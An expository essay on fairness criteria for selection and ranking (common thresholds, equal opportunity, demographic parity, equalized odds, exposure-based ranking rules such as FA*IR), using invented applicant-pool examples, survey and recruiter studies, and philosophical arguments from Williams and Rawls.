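According to a principle in *Fair equality of chances*, people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same prospects of benefiting, whatever their group. If the benefit is being selected, the two sides disagree about what justifies selecting some candidates and not others. Supporters of the common threshold say it is the evidence about each candidate, so candidates with equally strong records are owed the same decision. Supporters of equal opportunity say it is whether the candidate would succeed, so qualified candidates are owed the same chance of selection whatever their group.

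In the applicant pool, each side can show that the other gives some qualified people unequal chances:

| Chance of a place for a qualified person | Common threshold: A | Common threshold: B | Equal opportunity: A | Equal opportunity: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Score 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Score 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All qualified people | 72.6% | 47.4% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

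Under the common threshold, two qualified people with the same score always have the same chance. Equal opportunity makes the last row equal by making the first two unequal. A qualified group A candidate who scores 0.9 and loses the lottery can point to someone in group B with the same score and ability who was certain of a place. A qualified group B candidate who scores 0.5 and is rejected under the common threshold has no such counterpart in group A.

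That candidate may still have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates comparative complaints, which are about how a person is treated relative to others, from non-comparative ones. The non-comparative complaint is that the selector has misjudged a qualified person, and any of the 150 qualified people in group A who score 0.5 could also make it. The comparative complaint is that qualified people in group B are more likely to score 0.5.

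The reason for their low scores determines how strong that complaint is and whether it is a complaint against the selector. If the selector chose a test that works badly for group B when a better one was available, it is applying a common threshold to evidence that it made worse for that group. Equal opportunity is then a reasonable remedy until the selector improves the test, although group A's candidates bear part of the burden. If the selector has already collected the best evidence it reasonably could, the case for the common threshold is stronger, because equal opportunity would mean rejecting people with better records to equalize the average chances of qualified candidates in each group, and no individual candidate experiences that average.

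## How does this differ from selecting every group at the same rate?

Supporters of the common threshold and supporters of equal opportunity disagree about which fact about a candidate should matter, but both make selection depend on one. Demographic parity does not. It requires only that the selector accept the same share of each group's candidates:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B).

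The two groups in the invented applicant pool are the same size, so each gets 350 of the 700 places. In group A, the selector picks 350 people by lot from the 500 candidates who score 0.9, and 315 of those picked are qualified. In group B, the selector takes all 200 candidates who score 0.9 and 150 of those who score 0.5, of whom 180 + 75 = 255 are qualified.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Qualified people selected | True positive rate: A | True positive rate: B |
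|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 500 | 200 | 630 | 72.6% | 47.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 409 | 291 | 594 | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Demographic parity | 350 | 350 | 570 | 50.8% | 67.1% |

Qualified people in group B are less likely to be selected than those in group A under the common threshold, but more likely under demographic parity. Switching from the common threshold to equal opportunity moves 91 places from group A to group B, and switching from there to parity moves another 59. Demographic parity is therefore not a stricter form of equal opportunity, because a selector who makes the second switch creates a new inequality between qualified people.

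### One formula, several rules

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, show that these rules share a single form. Any claim of discrimination compares people who are alike in some respect. When a woman at a consulting firm complains that it treats her worse than the men in her position, she implicitly allows the firm to treat other positions differently. Write Z for the respect in which the people are alike. A selector satisfies conditional parity if, for each value z that the rule covers,

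P(selected | Z = z, group A) = P(selected | Z = z, group B).

| What Z records | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Demographic parity |
| Stated qualifications, such as a degree or a license | Conditional demographic parity |
| The score | Equal chances for equal scores, which a common threshold guarantees |
| Whether the candidate is qualified, for qualified candidates only | Equal opportunity |
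| Whether the candidate is qualified, for everyone | Equalized odds |

Conditional demographic parity can come close to either demographic parity or the common threshold, depending on which qualifications the selector states. Suppose the job requires a license held by exactly the candidates who score 0.5 or more. That includes 800 people in group A and 500 in group B. To fill 700 places at equal rates, the selector takes 53.8% of the license holders in each group, or 431 people from A and 269 from B. About 602 of the 700 are qualified, and the true positive rates are 62.5% for A and 56.5% for B. The rule would give the same result as the common threshold if only candidates at 0.9 held the license, and the same result as demographic parity if everyone did.

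The choice of Z can also reverse which group appears to be favored. In fall 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared men and women who had applied to the same department and found a small bias in favor of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of their applicants. This finding clears the university only if an applicant's choice of department is a fair reason for a lower chance of admission.

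Selectors can abuse this freedom. American car insurers have long charged more in mainly minority neighborhoods, citing a higher risk of accidents. If Z includes the zip code, conditional parity compares only people in the same neighborhood. In a segregated city, few neighborhoods have enough people from both groups to compare, so the insurer satisfies conditional parity almost automatically. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns of this abuse and recommends that experts in the field or legal officials decide which qualifications may count.

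Even a reasonable Z leaves room for abuse. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who wants to avoid a minority group. Of every 1,000 people, 100 belong to the minority, and 90 of those have low credit scores. Of the other 900, 90 also have low scores. The advertiser shows everyone with a low score a hostile message. People with similar credit get the same treatment, but the advertiser drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. A check for demographic parity would reveal this difference.

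### What demographic parity permits and forbids

Demographic parity doesn't depend on who is qualified, so a selector can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the selector takes 350 of group A's best candidates and picks 350 from group B at random, both selection rates are 35%, but group B's true positive rate drops from 67.1% to 35%. A hostile selector could take all 350 from the group B candidates who score 0.1, and only about 35 of them would be qualified.

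Dwork and colleagues call the hostile version a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the selector picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against choosing its members later. They report a milder version at some firms whose auditors count interviews with minority candidates. The firms invite enough of these candidates but take less care to invite the strongest.

A selector can also be careless without ill intent, and Hardt and colleagues point out that this happens naturally when there is little data about one group. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one culture steers its most talented students toward engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while another culture does the reverse. An employer who ignores this and recruits economics students from both at equal rates gets the less talented students from the first culture and the most talented from the second.

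Careless selection in one group loses more qualified people under equal opportunity than under parity. If the selector picked at random from group B, it would have to give the group about 414 places to accept the same share of qualified people from both groups. It would then accept about 414 qualified people in total instead of 594, a loss of 180, compared with a loss of 122 under parity. Equal opportunity doesn't prevent sabotage, though, since a selector with places to spare could meet it and still accept any number of unqualified people from one group.

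Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action" to keep parity while preventing its worst abuses. The selector first matches members of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group, making the matches as similar as possible overall, and then gives each disadvantaged member their counterparts' chances of selection. Similar people within each group still get similar treatment, so the selector cannot deliberately choose poorly qualified members of the disadvantaged group.

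Even with this repair, parity still forbids perfect selection when base rates differ, which is the other standard objection to it. Suppose there were 1,000 places and the selector knew exactly who was qualified. The selector could accept all 620 qualified people in group A and all 380 in group B. Parity would require 500 from each group, so the selector would have to reject 120 qualified people from A and accept 120 unqualified people from B. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect prediction, which Hardt and colleagues argue can hardly be discriminatory because it matches what actually happens.

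The objection, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) presents it, assumes that the link between group and outcome is itself unobjectionable. Its supporters often leave this premise unstated. Someone who thinks injustice caused group B's lower base rate can accept that the prediction is perfect and still object to distributing places by it.

### Can parity hold together with equal error rates?

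Suppose a selector satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups have the same true positive rate T and the same false positive rate F. If the base rates are p for group A and q for group B, the selection rates are

group A: pT + (1 − p)F

group B: qT + (1 − q)F.

Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of

(p − q)(T − F).

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or T = F. If T = F, qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified people. In the applicant pool, T and F would both have to be 35%, and the selector would choose 350 qualified people, as many as it could expect from choosing at random.

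The formula also gives the size of the gap between the groups' selection rates. The better a selector is at distinguishing qualified people from unqualified ones, the larger T − F and this gap become. A perfect selector has T = 1 and F = 0, so the gap equals the 24-point difference between the base rates. Equal opportunity in the pool comes close to equalized odds, with T at 59.4% and F at about 10.7%. The formula predicts a gap of 11.7 points, and the actual selection rates, 40.9% and 29.1%, are 11.8 points apart.

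Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the same result and explain it with a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. For each group, the points that produce a given selection rate lie on a straight line that slopes downward, because a selector who accepts more qualified people must accept fewer unqualified ones to keep the total constant. The slope is −(1 − p)/p, where p is the share of the group that is qualified. This gives −0.61 for group A and −1.63 for group B. Because the slopes differ, the two lines cross only once. For a selection rate of 35%, they cross where the true and false positive rates are both 35%, on the diagonal that represents random selection.

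Bargh and colleagues recommend finding out whether base rates differ between groups before interpreting a test for parity. A selector may fail the test despite having equal error rates across groups, or pass it despite having very unequal ones.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can hold together without equalized odds, because the selector can let the false positive rates differ. In the applicant pool, however, meeting both requires deliberately choosing worse candidates from group B. At most 315 of the 350 people selected from group A can be qualified, so the highest true positive rate the groups can share is 50.8%. At that rate, the selector takes 193 qualified people from group B, although the best 350 candidates there include 255. For example, the selector could reject 152 of the 200 people who score 0.9, accept all 300 who score 0.5, and fill the last two places from those who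 score 0.1.

The change gives 62 of group B's places to unqualified people instead of qualified ones, so the total number of qualified people selected falls from 570 to about 508. Nobody in group A gains. Philosophers call this leveling down, and it is hard to see whom it treats more fairly.

Satisfying both criteria reduces accuracy less when base rates are close. Google's *Fairness*, a page from an online course, gives an example in which 28% of one group and 25% of the other are qualified. The model selects 25% of each group and a third of each group's qualified members, which is only slightly better than a lottery, which would select a quarter of them. Bargh and colleagues construct an example with a wider gap and more accurate selection, in which a bank preselects mortgage applicants. One third of experienced workers and one tenth of young workers would repay on time. The bank preselects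 30% of each group and 70% of each group's good borrowers, but 78% of the experienced workers it preselects would repay on time, compared with 23% of the young ones.

### The case for demographic parity

The most practical argument for parity is that employers can check it by counting applicants and hires in each group, without knowing who would have succeeded. They don't have that information for the applicants they reject, and their ratings of the people they hire may reflect managers' prejudices.

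Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research center, report that Dutch investigators use a version of parity for this reason. They compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, which is equivalent to comparing selection rates. One investigation applied this method to checks on whether students were entitled to their government grants. The result can show that a system selects some groups more often, but not whether it makes more mistakes about them.

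Unequal selection rates can also be evidence that opportunities were unequal earlier on. The political theorist Anne Phillips defends equal outcomes between groups as an indicator of equal opportunity between individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stanford's reading guide *Equality of Outcome* says Phillips argues in *Defending equality of outcome* (2004) that anyone who takes equal opportunity seriously for race, gender and political representation should expect equal outcomes.

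An indicator can mislead, as the Berkeley admissions figures did. Ritov and colleagues give another example from Washington State, where the American Civil Liberties Union found that Black adults were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. They argue that this figure alone does not prove that the police targeted Black people, because it does not account for how many people in each group used cannabis. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that equal rates can mislead too, since a model can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, with the effects canceling out. Phillips's argument therefore supports using selection rates to decide where to investigate. It gives less support to requiring every selector to equalize them, because a selector can do so without changing the earlier opportunities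 that the rates were supposed to indicate.

A bolder defense holds that parity is right when the differences between groups are themselves unjust. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, develop this idea by distinguishing people's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and the evidence of those abilities that a selector sees. Groups with equal potential can look different to a selector for two reasons. In an example the paper takes from Reuben Binns, women seem less likely than men to repay loans. Lenders may have been more lenient when men paid late, so equally reliable women have worse credit histories. Or women may really find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents.

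Women are not responsible for the difference in either case. This suggests that a selector should use parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap comes from faulty measurement or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues consider this the natural way to justify parity, but they reject it as a general rule because of two counterexamples.

In one example, discrimination has kept a group poor, so its members live near polluting factories and their children are more often born with a painful and life-shortening disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines in the child, and a perfect test shows which children need it. The difference between the groups is plainly unjust. Yet treating both groups at the same rate would mean withholding the treatment from a child who needs it or giving it to one who doesn't, and nobody has any reason to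 prefer that.

In the other example, an algorithm sends drones to rescue people from a flood. Drones save more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs, and one group lives mostly in the city, so its members are ten times as likely to survive. The groups don't live in different places because of injustice. Hertweck and colleagues still think giving both groups equal chances of rescue would be fairer, and that the algorithm should balance this against the number of lives saved.

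The medical example is a weaker objection to parity in hiring or admissions, where nearly everyone who applies wants a place and accepting one person means rejecting another. Hertweck and colleagues reply that selection doesn't always benefit the person selected, since a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding. That is a fair point about some students and borrowers, but those who would do well still compete with one another.

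Parity and the principle about equally qualified candidates seem to require the same thing when everyone is qualified. In the flood example, everyone needs rescuing, so if need is what qualifies a person for help, everyone is qualified and the true positive rate is the same as the selection rate. The same is true of a public secondary school that any child in the neighborhood may attend and that fills its places by lottery, which Ritov and colleagues give as an example of a suitable use for parity. Loans are different because some applicants would repay them and others would not.

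### Which rule do people prefer?

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries: China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents chose the rule they considered most appropriate for hiring salespeople, for an employee award, and for an art prize open to students with and without artist parents. The options were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, and selecting equal numbers from each group regardless of its size.

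Equal opportunity was the most popular choice in Japan and the United States, while French respondents preferred equal numbers. Equalized odds came first in China, although the favorite there varied with the scenario. Respondents' choices depended more on their country than on their gender or religion.

These preferences may not be firm. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the 1,533 of 4,000 respondents, including 241 in France, who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. Between 30% and 40% of this group in each country chose the same rule in all three scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that the French respondents may have picked equal numbers because it was the easiest rule to understand, or even at random. The English questionnaire in their appendix also explains demographic parity and equal numbers in the same words, so anyone who read that version could easily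 have confused the two.

Smaller surveys also conflict. In a German survey of 258 people, cited by Sasaki and colleagues, respondents viewed equalized odds favorably for recruitment. Among the 12 participants in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), equalized odds had 67% support, demographic parity 43%, and ignoring group membership 42%. But in a survey of 100 people about predicting crime and skin cancer, demographic parity was the most popular of four rules in both cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls equal rates of positive predictions meaningless for predicting disease, since a group with more illness needs more diagnoses.

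## What changes when candidates are ranked?

A lender can approve two equally qualified borrowers, but a recruiter's search page has to put one of two equally qualified candidates above the other, and the higher place is an advantage. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), an employee of a Danish recruitment agency described working down from the top of the list until the shortlist held 30 qualified people. Page two might contain just as many qualified people, the employee said, "but they won't get the offer because they're not in the top".

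A ranking distributes exposure, which is the attention a candidate gets from their position in the list. The ranking's fairness depends on how much exposure each candidate receives.

### Small differences in merit, large differences in exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a website that shows employers six software engineers, three from each of two groups. A candidate's merit here is the share of employers who would find that candidate relevant. Researchers often assume that the exposure of each rank is 1/log2(rank + 1), which gives these figures:

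| Rank | Group | Merit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Average merit is 0.81 in group A and 0.78 in group B, but average exposure is 0.71 and 0.39. Group B has 4% less merit but gets 45% less exposure. The exposure formula is a convention, and a website can replace it with its own measurements of how many people look at each position.

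Ranking by merit is still best for employers. If a list's usefulness is the sum of each candidate's merit times their exposure, moving a better candidate above a worse one always increases that sum.

Singh and Joachims let the website show different orders to different employers, so that it can control each candidate's average exposure. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. Each cell will hold the chance that the candidate gets that rank, so every row and every column must add up to 1.
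2. Write the fairness requirement as an equation about these chances.
3. Have a computer find the chances that make the list most useful while satisfying the equation.
4. Break the grid down into a mix of ordinary rankings, and pick one at random for each search. The website can tie the pick to the employer's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

Their simplest requirement is equal average exposure for each group, which is demographic parity applied to rankings. In the example, the website can meet it by alternating between the groups down the list, starting with A for half the employers and with B for the other half. A second requirement makes each group's exposure proportional to its average merit. To meet it, the website still alternates but starts with A for about 57% of employers.

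| Rule | A's average exposure | B's average exposure | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by merit | 0.71 | 0.39 | none |
| Equal exposure for each group | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4% |
| Exposure proportional to group merit | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.4% |

Both rules cause little loss here because the six candidates are so similar. Singh and Joachims also consider what would happen if group B's merits were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure ignores merit, so it would produce the same alternating lists as before, but the loss would rise to 21%. Exact proportionality would be impossible, because group A would be due about 40 times as much exposure as group B, and no order of six names can give one group more than 1.8 times the exposure of the other.

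A third requirement makes each group's clicks proportional to its merit. This is no more meritocratic than equal exposure, because Singh and Joachims assume that a candidate's clicks equal exposure times merit, so clicks are already proportional to merit when everyone has the same exposure. In the example, the result is almost identical to equal exposure for each group. If the website applied the requirement to individuals, it would have to list everybody in random order.

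The second requirement, exposure proportional to merit, constrains only group averages. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) overstates it by describing it as giving equal visibility to everyone of the same merit. In the alternating lists, the best candidate in group A gets an average exposure of 0.84 and the third best gets 0.37, although their merits differ by just 0.02. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem and note that a website could treat each person as a group of one. All six candidates would then get an average exposure between 0.53 and 0.57. Only this individual version guarantees equal exposure to equally qualified candidates.

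### Shuffling candidates who are tied

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) apply the principle directly to rankings in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. They argue that in any given search, items of equal merit should get equal exposure on average, and better items should still come before worse ones.

Any fixed list violates this rule when two candidates tie. Suppose three candidates tie for first place, and a reader who looks at one candidate has a 50% chance of going on to the next. The three positions then have exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so a fixed list gives one candidate four times as much exposure as another who is just as good. If the website shuffles the three for each search, each gets an average exposure of 0.58. The list is just as useful to readers, because the three best candidates are still at the top.

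Ties matter a lot in the invented applicant pool, where 700 candidates share the top score of 0.9. A website that listed them by registration date might put all 500 from group A first, and a recruiter who read the first 100 profiles would see nobody from group B. If the website shuffled them, the recruiter would see about 29 people from group B on average. Shuffling is the ranking equivalent of a common threshold, and it has the same drawback that qualified people in group B get less exposure on average than those in group A.

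Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026), in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, point out that ties are common because people judging candidates often cannot separate them, and that breaking ties arbitrarily can favor one group. They look for the fair ranking closest to the original, where "fair" means that members of both groups have an equal chance of ranking near the top. This is a form of parity, and it may require the website to reorder candidates who were not tied. If the goal is only to treat equally qualified candidates equally, shuffling those who are tied is enough.

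In Singh and Joachims's example, the rule proposed by Diaz and colleagues changes nothing, because no two of the six candidates have exactly the same merit. But if the website rounded merit to one decimal place, all six would have a merit of 0.8, and each would get an exposure of 0.55. So group B gets either 45% less exposure than group A or the same amount, depending on how finely the website grades candidates.

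A website can avoid such an abrupt change by shuffling the whole ranking slightly. Diaz and colleagues test a method that fills each place in turn by a lottery among the remaining items, giving better items better odds. A single setting makes the odds steeper or flatter. Flat odds equalize exposure but no longer keep the best items near the top, while steep odds bring back the original list. In tests on document search and film recommendations, this lottery gave relevant items more exposure than randomly swapping items did, at every level of inequality.

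### Evening out attention over many searches

Instead of relying on chance, a website that handles many searches can also track the attention each person has received and adjust later rankings. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) requires the total attention each person receives over a series of rankings to be proportional to their total merit. The paper notes that a single ranking can rarely achieve this, because a person's position affects how much attention they get but not their merit.

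Suppose two candidates, Clara and Dan, appear in every search. The first place gets 80% of the attention and the second gets 20%. Clara is somewhat better, and her merit entitles her to 65%. Before each search, the website chooses the order that will keep each person's total attention closest to the share they are due.

| Search | Who is first | Clara's attention so far | What Clara is due so far |
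|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clara | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Clara | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 3 | Dan | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 4 | Clara | 2.60 | 2.60 |

After four searches, both have exactly what they are due. The website can also limit how much worse any single list may be than the list sorted by merit. If it allows no loss, it can only reorder people who are tied. *What's in a Query* (2025) takes a similar approach, adjusting each list as a search arrives without knowing the later searches.

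This method satisfies the principle for people with equal merit in fact, not only on average. It goes further than the principle by also setting how much more attention a better candidate gets. Dan comes first in one search out of four even though Clara is known to be better. Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule that would prohibit this, since it never allows a selector to favor a worse candidate over a better one.

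Diaz and colleagues also point out that keeping a running total of each person's exposure can lead a system to make up for a shortfall in the wrong searches. For example, a nurse who got too little attention from hospitals might appear near the top when a firm looks for an accountant. They therefore recommend measuring exposure separately for each kind of search.

Biega and colleagues also describe cases in which everyone should get the same attention regardless of merit. An information page about an election has to list the candidates in some order but should not favor any of them. A website's operators might also choose equal attention if they suspect that their merit scores are biased and cannot correct them.

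### A minimum share at the top of the list

Other methods count people instead of measuring exposure. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) checks whether a list includes enough members of a protected group, such as women or people with disabilities, in the top one, top two, top three results and so on, because nobody knows where a recruiter will stop reading. In a search for economists on the job platform XING, women made up 27% of the top 40 results but only 10% of the top ten.

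The user picks a minimum share, p, for the protected group. The test compares the list with one in which a biased coin fills each place, choosing someone from the protected group with probability p. It rejects the list if the coin would produce that few protected candidates or fewer with a probability of at most α. Suppose p is 0.4 and α is 0.1. The chance of no protected candidates in the first four places is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so this is allowed. The chance of none in the first five is 7.8%, so the list must have at least one by then. By the ninth place it must have two. The list of economists fails because it has one woman in first place followed by nine men.

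Checking every top section separately gives a fair list many chances to fail through bad luck, so Zehlike and colleagues make each check more lenient. Their algorithm, also called FA\*IR, then builds a list that passes every check and is otherwise as close as possible to the order of merit.

FA\*IR enforces a form of parity. The user chooses p, perhaps because of a legal quota, and the test doesn't depend on how many people in each group are qualified. Zehlike and colleagues say that the algorithm cannot determine whether a group ranks low for a good reason, and they expect the user to know already.

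In the applicant pool, with p at 0.5 and α at 0.1, group B would need at least 44 of the first 100 places. It would get 29 on average if the website shuffled everyone who scores 0.9. The website could meet the minimum throughout the first 400 places without listing anybody who scores below 0.9. But it would have to favor group B's candidates over group A's candidates with the same score, so equally qualified candidates would no longer get equal exposure.

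A minimum share of places for a group also doesn't guarantee a fair share for its qualified members. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) describes a case in which two groups are expected to contain equally many qualified candidates, but FA\*IR's rankings include far fewer of them from one group. This can happen when scores are less informative for that group, because more of its places then go to unqualified people.

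Another flaw of the coin is that its odds stay the same on every toss, while a real pool runs out of people. If three of ten applicants belong to the protected group and all three are already on the list, the chance that the next person is a member is zero, not 30%. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by comparing the list with names drawn from a hat without putting them back.

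The correction can change whether a list passes the test. Suppose the first five of the ten applicants are all from outside the protected group. Tossing the coin gives this result 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the list passes at α = 0.1, but drawing from the hat gives it only 8% of the time (21 in 252), so the list fails. The difference is small when the top section is less than about a tenth of the pool. The new test also covers the bottom of the list, where tossing the coin can leave a long run of people from one group because the other has run out.

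Cartier van Dissel and colleagues state that their goal is demographic parity. A test for equal opportunity would also need information about merit, which they leave for later work. A better count of a finite pool helps anyone who wants parity, but it doesn't bring the test closer to measuring equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates.

### When nobody knows who is better

Most of these methods treat merit scores as facts. If one applicant has a grade average of 3.91 and another has 3.90, the employer has almost no idea which would do the job better. Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) that the employer should treat the two similarly because of this uncertainty. They write that always preferring the applicant with 3.91 is close to breaking a tie at random, except that the employer can defend the rule.

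Their standard compares where a candidate appears with where the candidate probably belongs. For every candidate and every k,

P(candidate is in the top k of the list) ≥ φ × P(candidate is truly among the k best),

where φ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the rule is. Suppose the evidence gives Clara a 60% chance of being better than Dan, who has the other 40%. With φ = 1, Dan must come first at least 40% of the time and Clara at least 60%, so the shares are fixed. With φ = 0.5, Dan needs only 20%, and an employer who wants the better candidate on top will put Clara first the other 80% of the time.

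| φ | Clara is first | Dan is first | The better candidate is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |

A website can satisfy the strictest version without calculating these probabilities. For each candidate, it draws one plausible value of merit from the range the evidence supports, then sorts the candidates by those values. Clara's value will be higher in 60% of draws. For values of φ between 0 and 1, the website can mix such lists with the list sorted by expected merit. However, Singh and colleagues show that a computer can usually find a more useful ranking that is just as fair.

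This standard follows the principle by giving two candidates with identical evidence identical chances. It also goes beyond Guion's definition, which requires only that people equally likely to succeed be equally likely to get the job. Singh and colleagues specify how much of a chance the less promising candidate should have, and they present this as an axiom that cannot be proved.

The axiom is less attractive when the evidence is informative but incomplete. If one candidate scores 0.9 and another scores 0.5, the first is better with probability 0.45, the second is better with probability 0.05, and otherwise they are equal. If a coin breaks the ties, the strict version ranks the lower-scoring candidate first 30% of the time. An employer who hires whoever is ranked first would then get a qualified person 78% of the time, instead of 90% by always hiring the higher-scoring candidate.

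Singh and colleagues give an example with an even harsher result. A job website has one excellent candidate from the majority group and 100 minority candidates. One of the 100 is very slightly better than the majority candidate and the other 99 are unsuitable, but the website's data don't show which one is better. The strict rule requires the website to recommend each minority candidate 1% of the time and never recommend the majority candidate, because he is certainly not the best. Singh and colleagues use the example to show that the rule gives the website a strong reason to collect more data on minority candidates. Until it does, employers get an unsuitable recommendation 99% of the time. A lower φ makes this result less extreme.

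The strict rule lowered the quality of rankings only slightly in an experiment with film ratings. Singh and colleagues ranked random sets of 40 films from the MovieLens dataset after hiding 90% of the ratings to make each film's quality uncertain. The loss was less than one percentage point for comedies and did not exceed 2% in any version of the experiment. They add that the industry considers a 2% loss substantial.

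Films also differ from jobs because a website recommends the same films repeatedly. If a coin toss decides between two equally good candidates for one job, both have the same chance, but only one gets the job. If they compete many times this way, each wins about half. Outsiders can also check whether a long series of decisions was random, whereas nobody can verify that an employer used a lottery for a single vacancy. Singh and colleagues still consider a lottery fairer than an arbitrary rule when an employer cannot tell candidates apart.

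### What people in recruitment say and do

Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, the company that runs Denmark's largest job portal: 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of companies that hire. Asked what fairness in hiring meant to them, most talked about qualifications, saying that anyone who met the advertised requirements should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. Kaya and Bogers combined the answers into a definition of fairness under which all qualified candidates for a job should be equally likely to come to a recruiter's attention. This definition is close to the rule Diaz and colleagues proposed.

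Later in the interview, participants explained how they would check a list of 20 recommended candidates for fairness. Most still wanted everyone on the list to be qualified, but many now also compared groups. One recruiter said something was wrong if women made up half the pool but 18 of the 20 people on the shortlist. A job seeker thought a shortlist for a nursing job should contain mostly women because most nurses are women. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas. Kaya and Bogers conclude that conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates among qualified people, fits these answers well.

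The interview itself may have contributed to the shift. After participants gave their own definitions, the interviewers read out one that referred to differences between groups, then described a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men. It is also hard to judge whether a whole list is fair without counting something. People may hold both ideas at once, using qualifications to decide how to treat a person and group shares to check the result.

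A second study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), examined what Jobindex's recruiters did for 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, an algorithm recommended 100 candidates from the company's database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations before searching for themselves, or skip them. The search results hid names, photos and gender. The table shows the rate at which women were contacted divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

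| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| The algorithm alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the algorithm came closer to parity than either the algorithm itself or recruiters who didn't use it. Most of the improvement came after they had finished with the recommendations. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they picked from the algorithm's list and 0.88 among those they then found themselves. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches. But recruiters chose when to use the algorithm, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the jobs they used it for may already have differed from the others.

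The ratios are also weak evidence of how recruiters treat equally qualified candidates. Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, but for the main results they counted every available CV in the database as qualified, which makes it ordinary demographic parity. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, women would get fewer messages even if recruiters treated every qualified person alike.

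The mix of vacancies cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears within job categories. Women were contacted at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 categories. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians, and even in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, it was 0.73. Men and women in the same category may still differ in experience or training. Kaya and Bogers leave a comparison based on actual qualifications to future research.

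## What if qualifications reflect unequal chances?

A selector can treat equally qualified candidates equally even if one group never had a chance to become qualified. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this in 1962 with an imaginary society in which warriors have great prestige and used to come only from wealthy families. Reformers open the competition to everyone and choose the strongest applicants. The new warriors still come from wealthy families, because everyone else is too badly fed to be strong enough.

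This competition can satisfy every version of the principle. If the judges measure strength accurately and accept everyone who is strong enough, people of equal strength get the same decision, and the rare poor applicant who is strong enough is as sure of a place as a rich one. Both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

A defender of the competition can say that the judges reject poor people for being weak, not for being poor, and that strength matters in a warrior. The usual answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such an opportunity is merely formal. The defender is right about the judges, but the objection is to the social conditions that determined who became strong.

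### Rawls and Roemer on fair chances

Rawls's fair equality of opportunity keeps selection on merit but also requires that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever social class they were born into. Williams's society fails this requirement because a poor child with the talent to become a warrior goes hungry.

Social class affects the abilities people develop and how hard they try, so it is hard to say which talent should count. Counting only native talent would avoid this problem, but native talent is hard to measure and a poor guide to whom to select. A tall, athletic person who has never played basketball is not better qualified for the team than a less gifted player who has trained for years. Rawls's second requirement therefore works better as a standard for how people become qualified than as an instruction to selectors.

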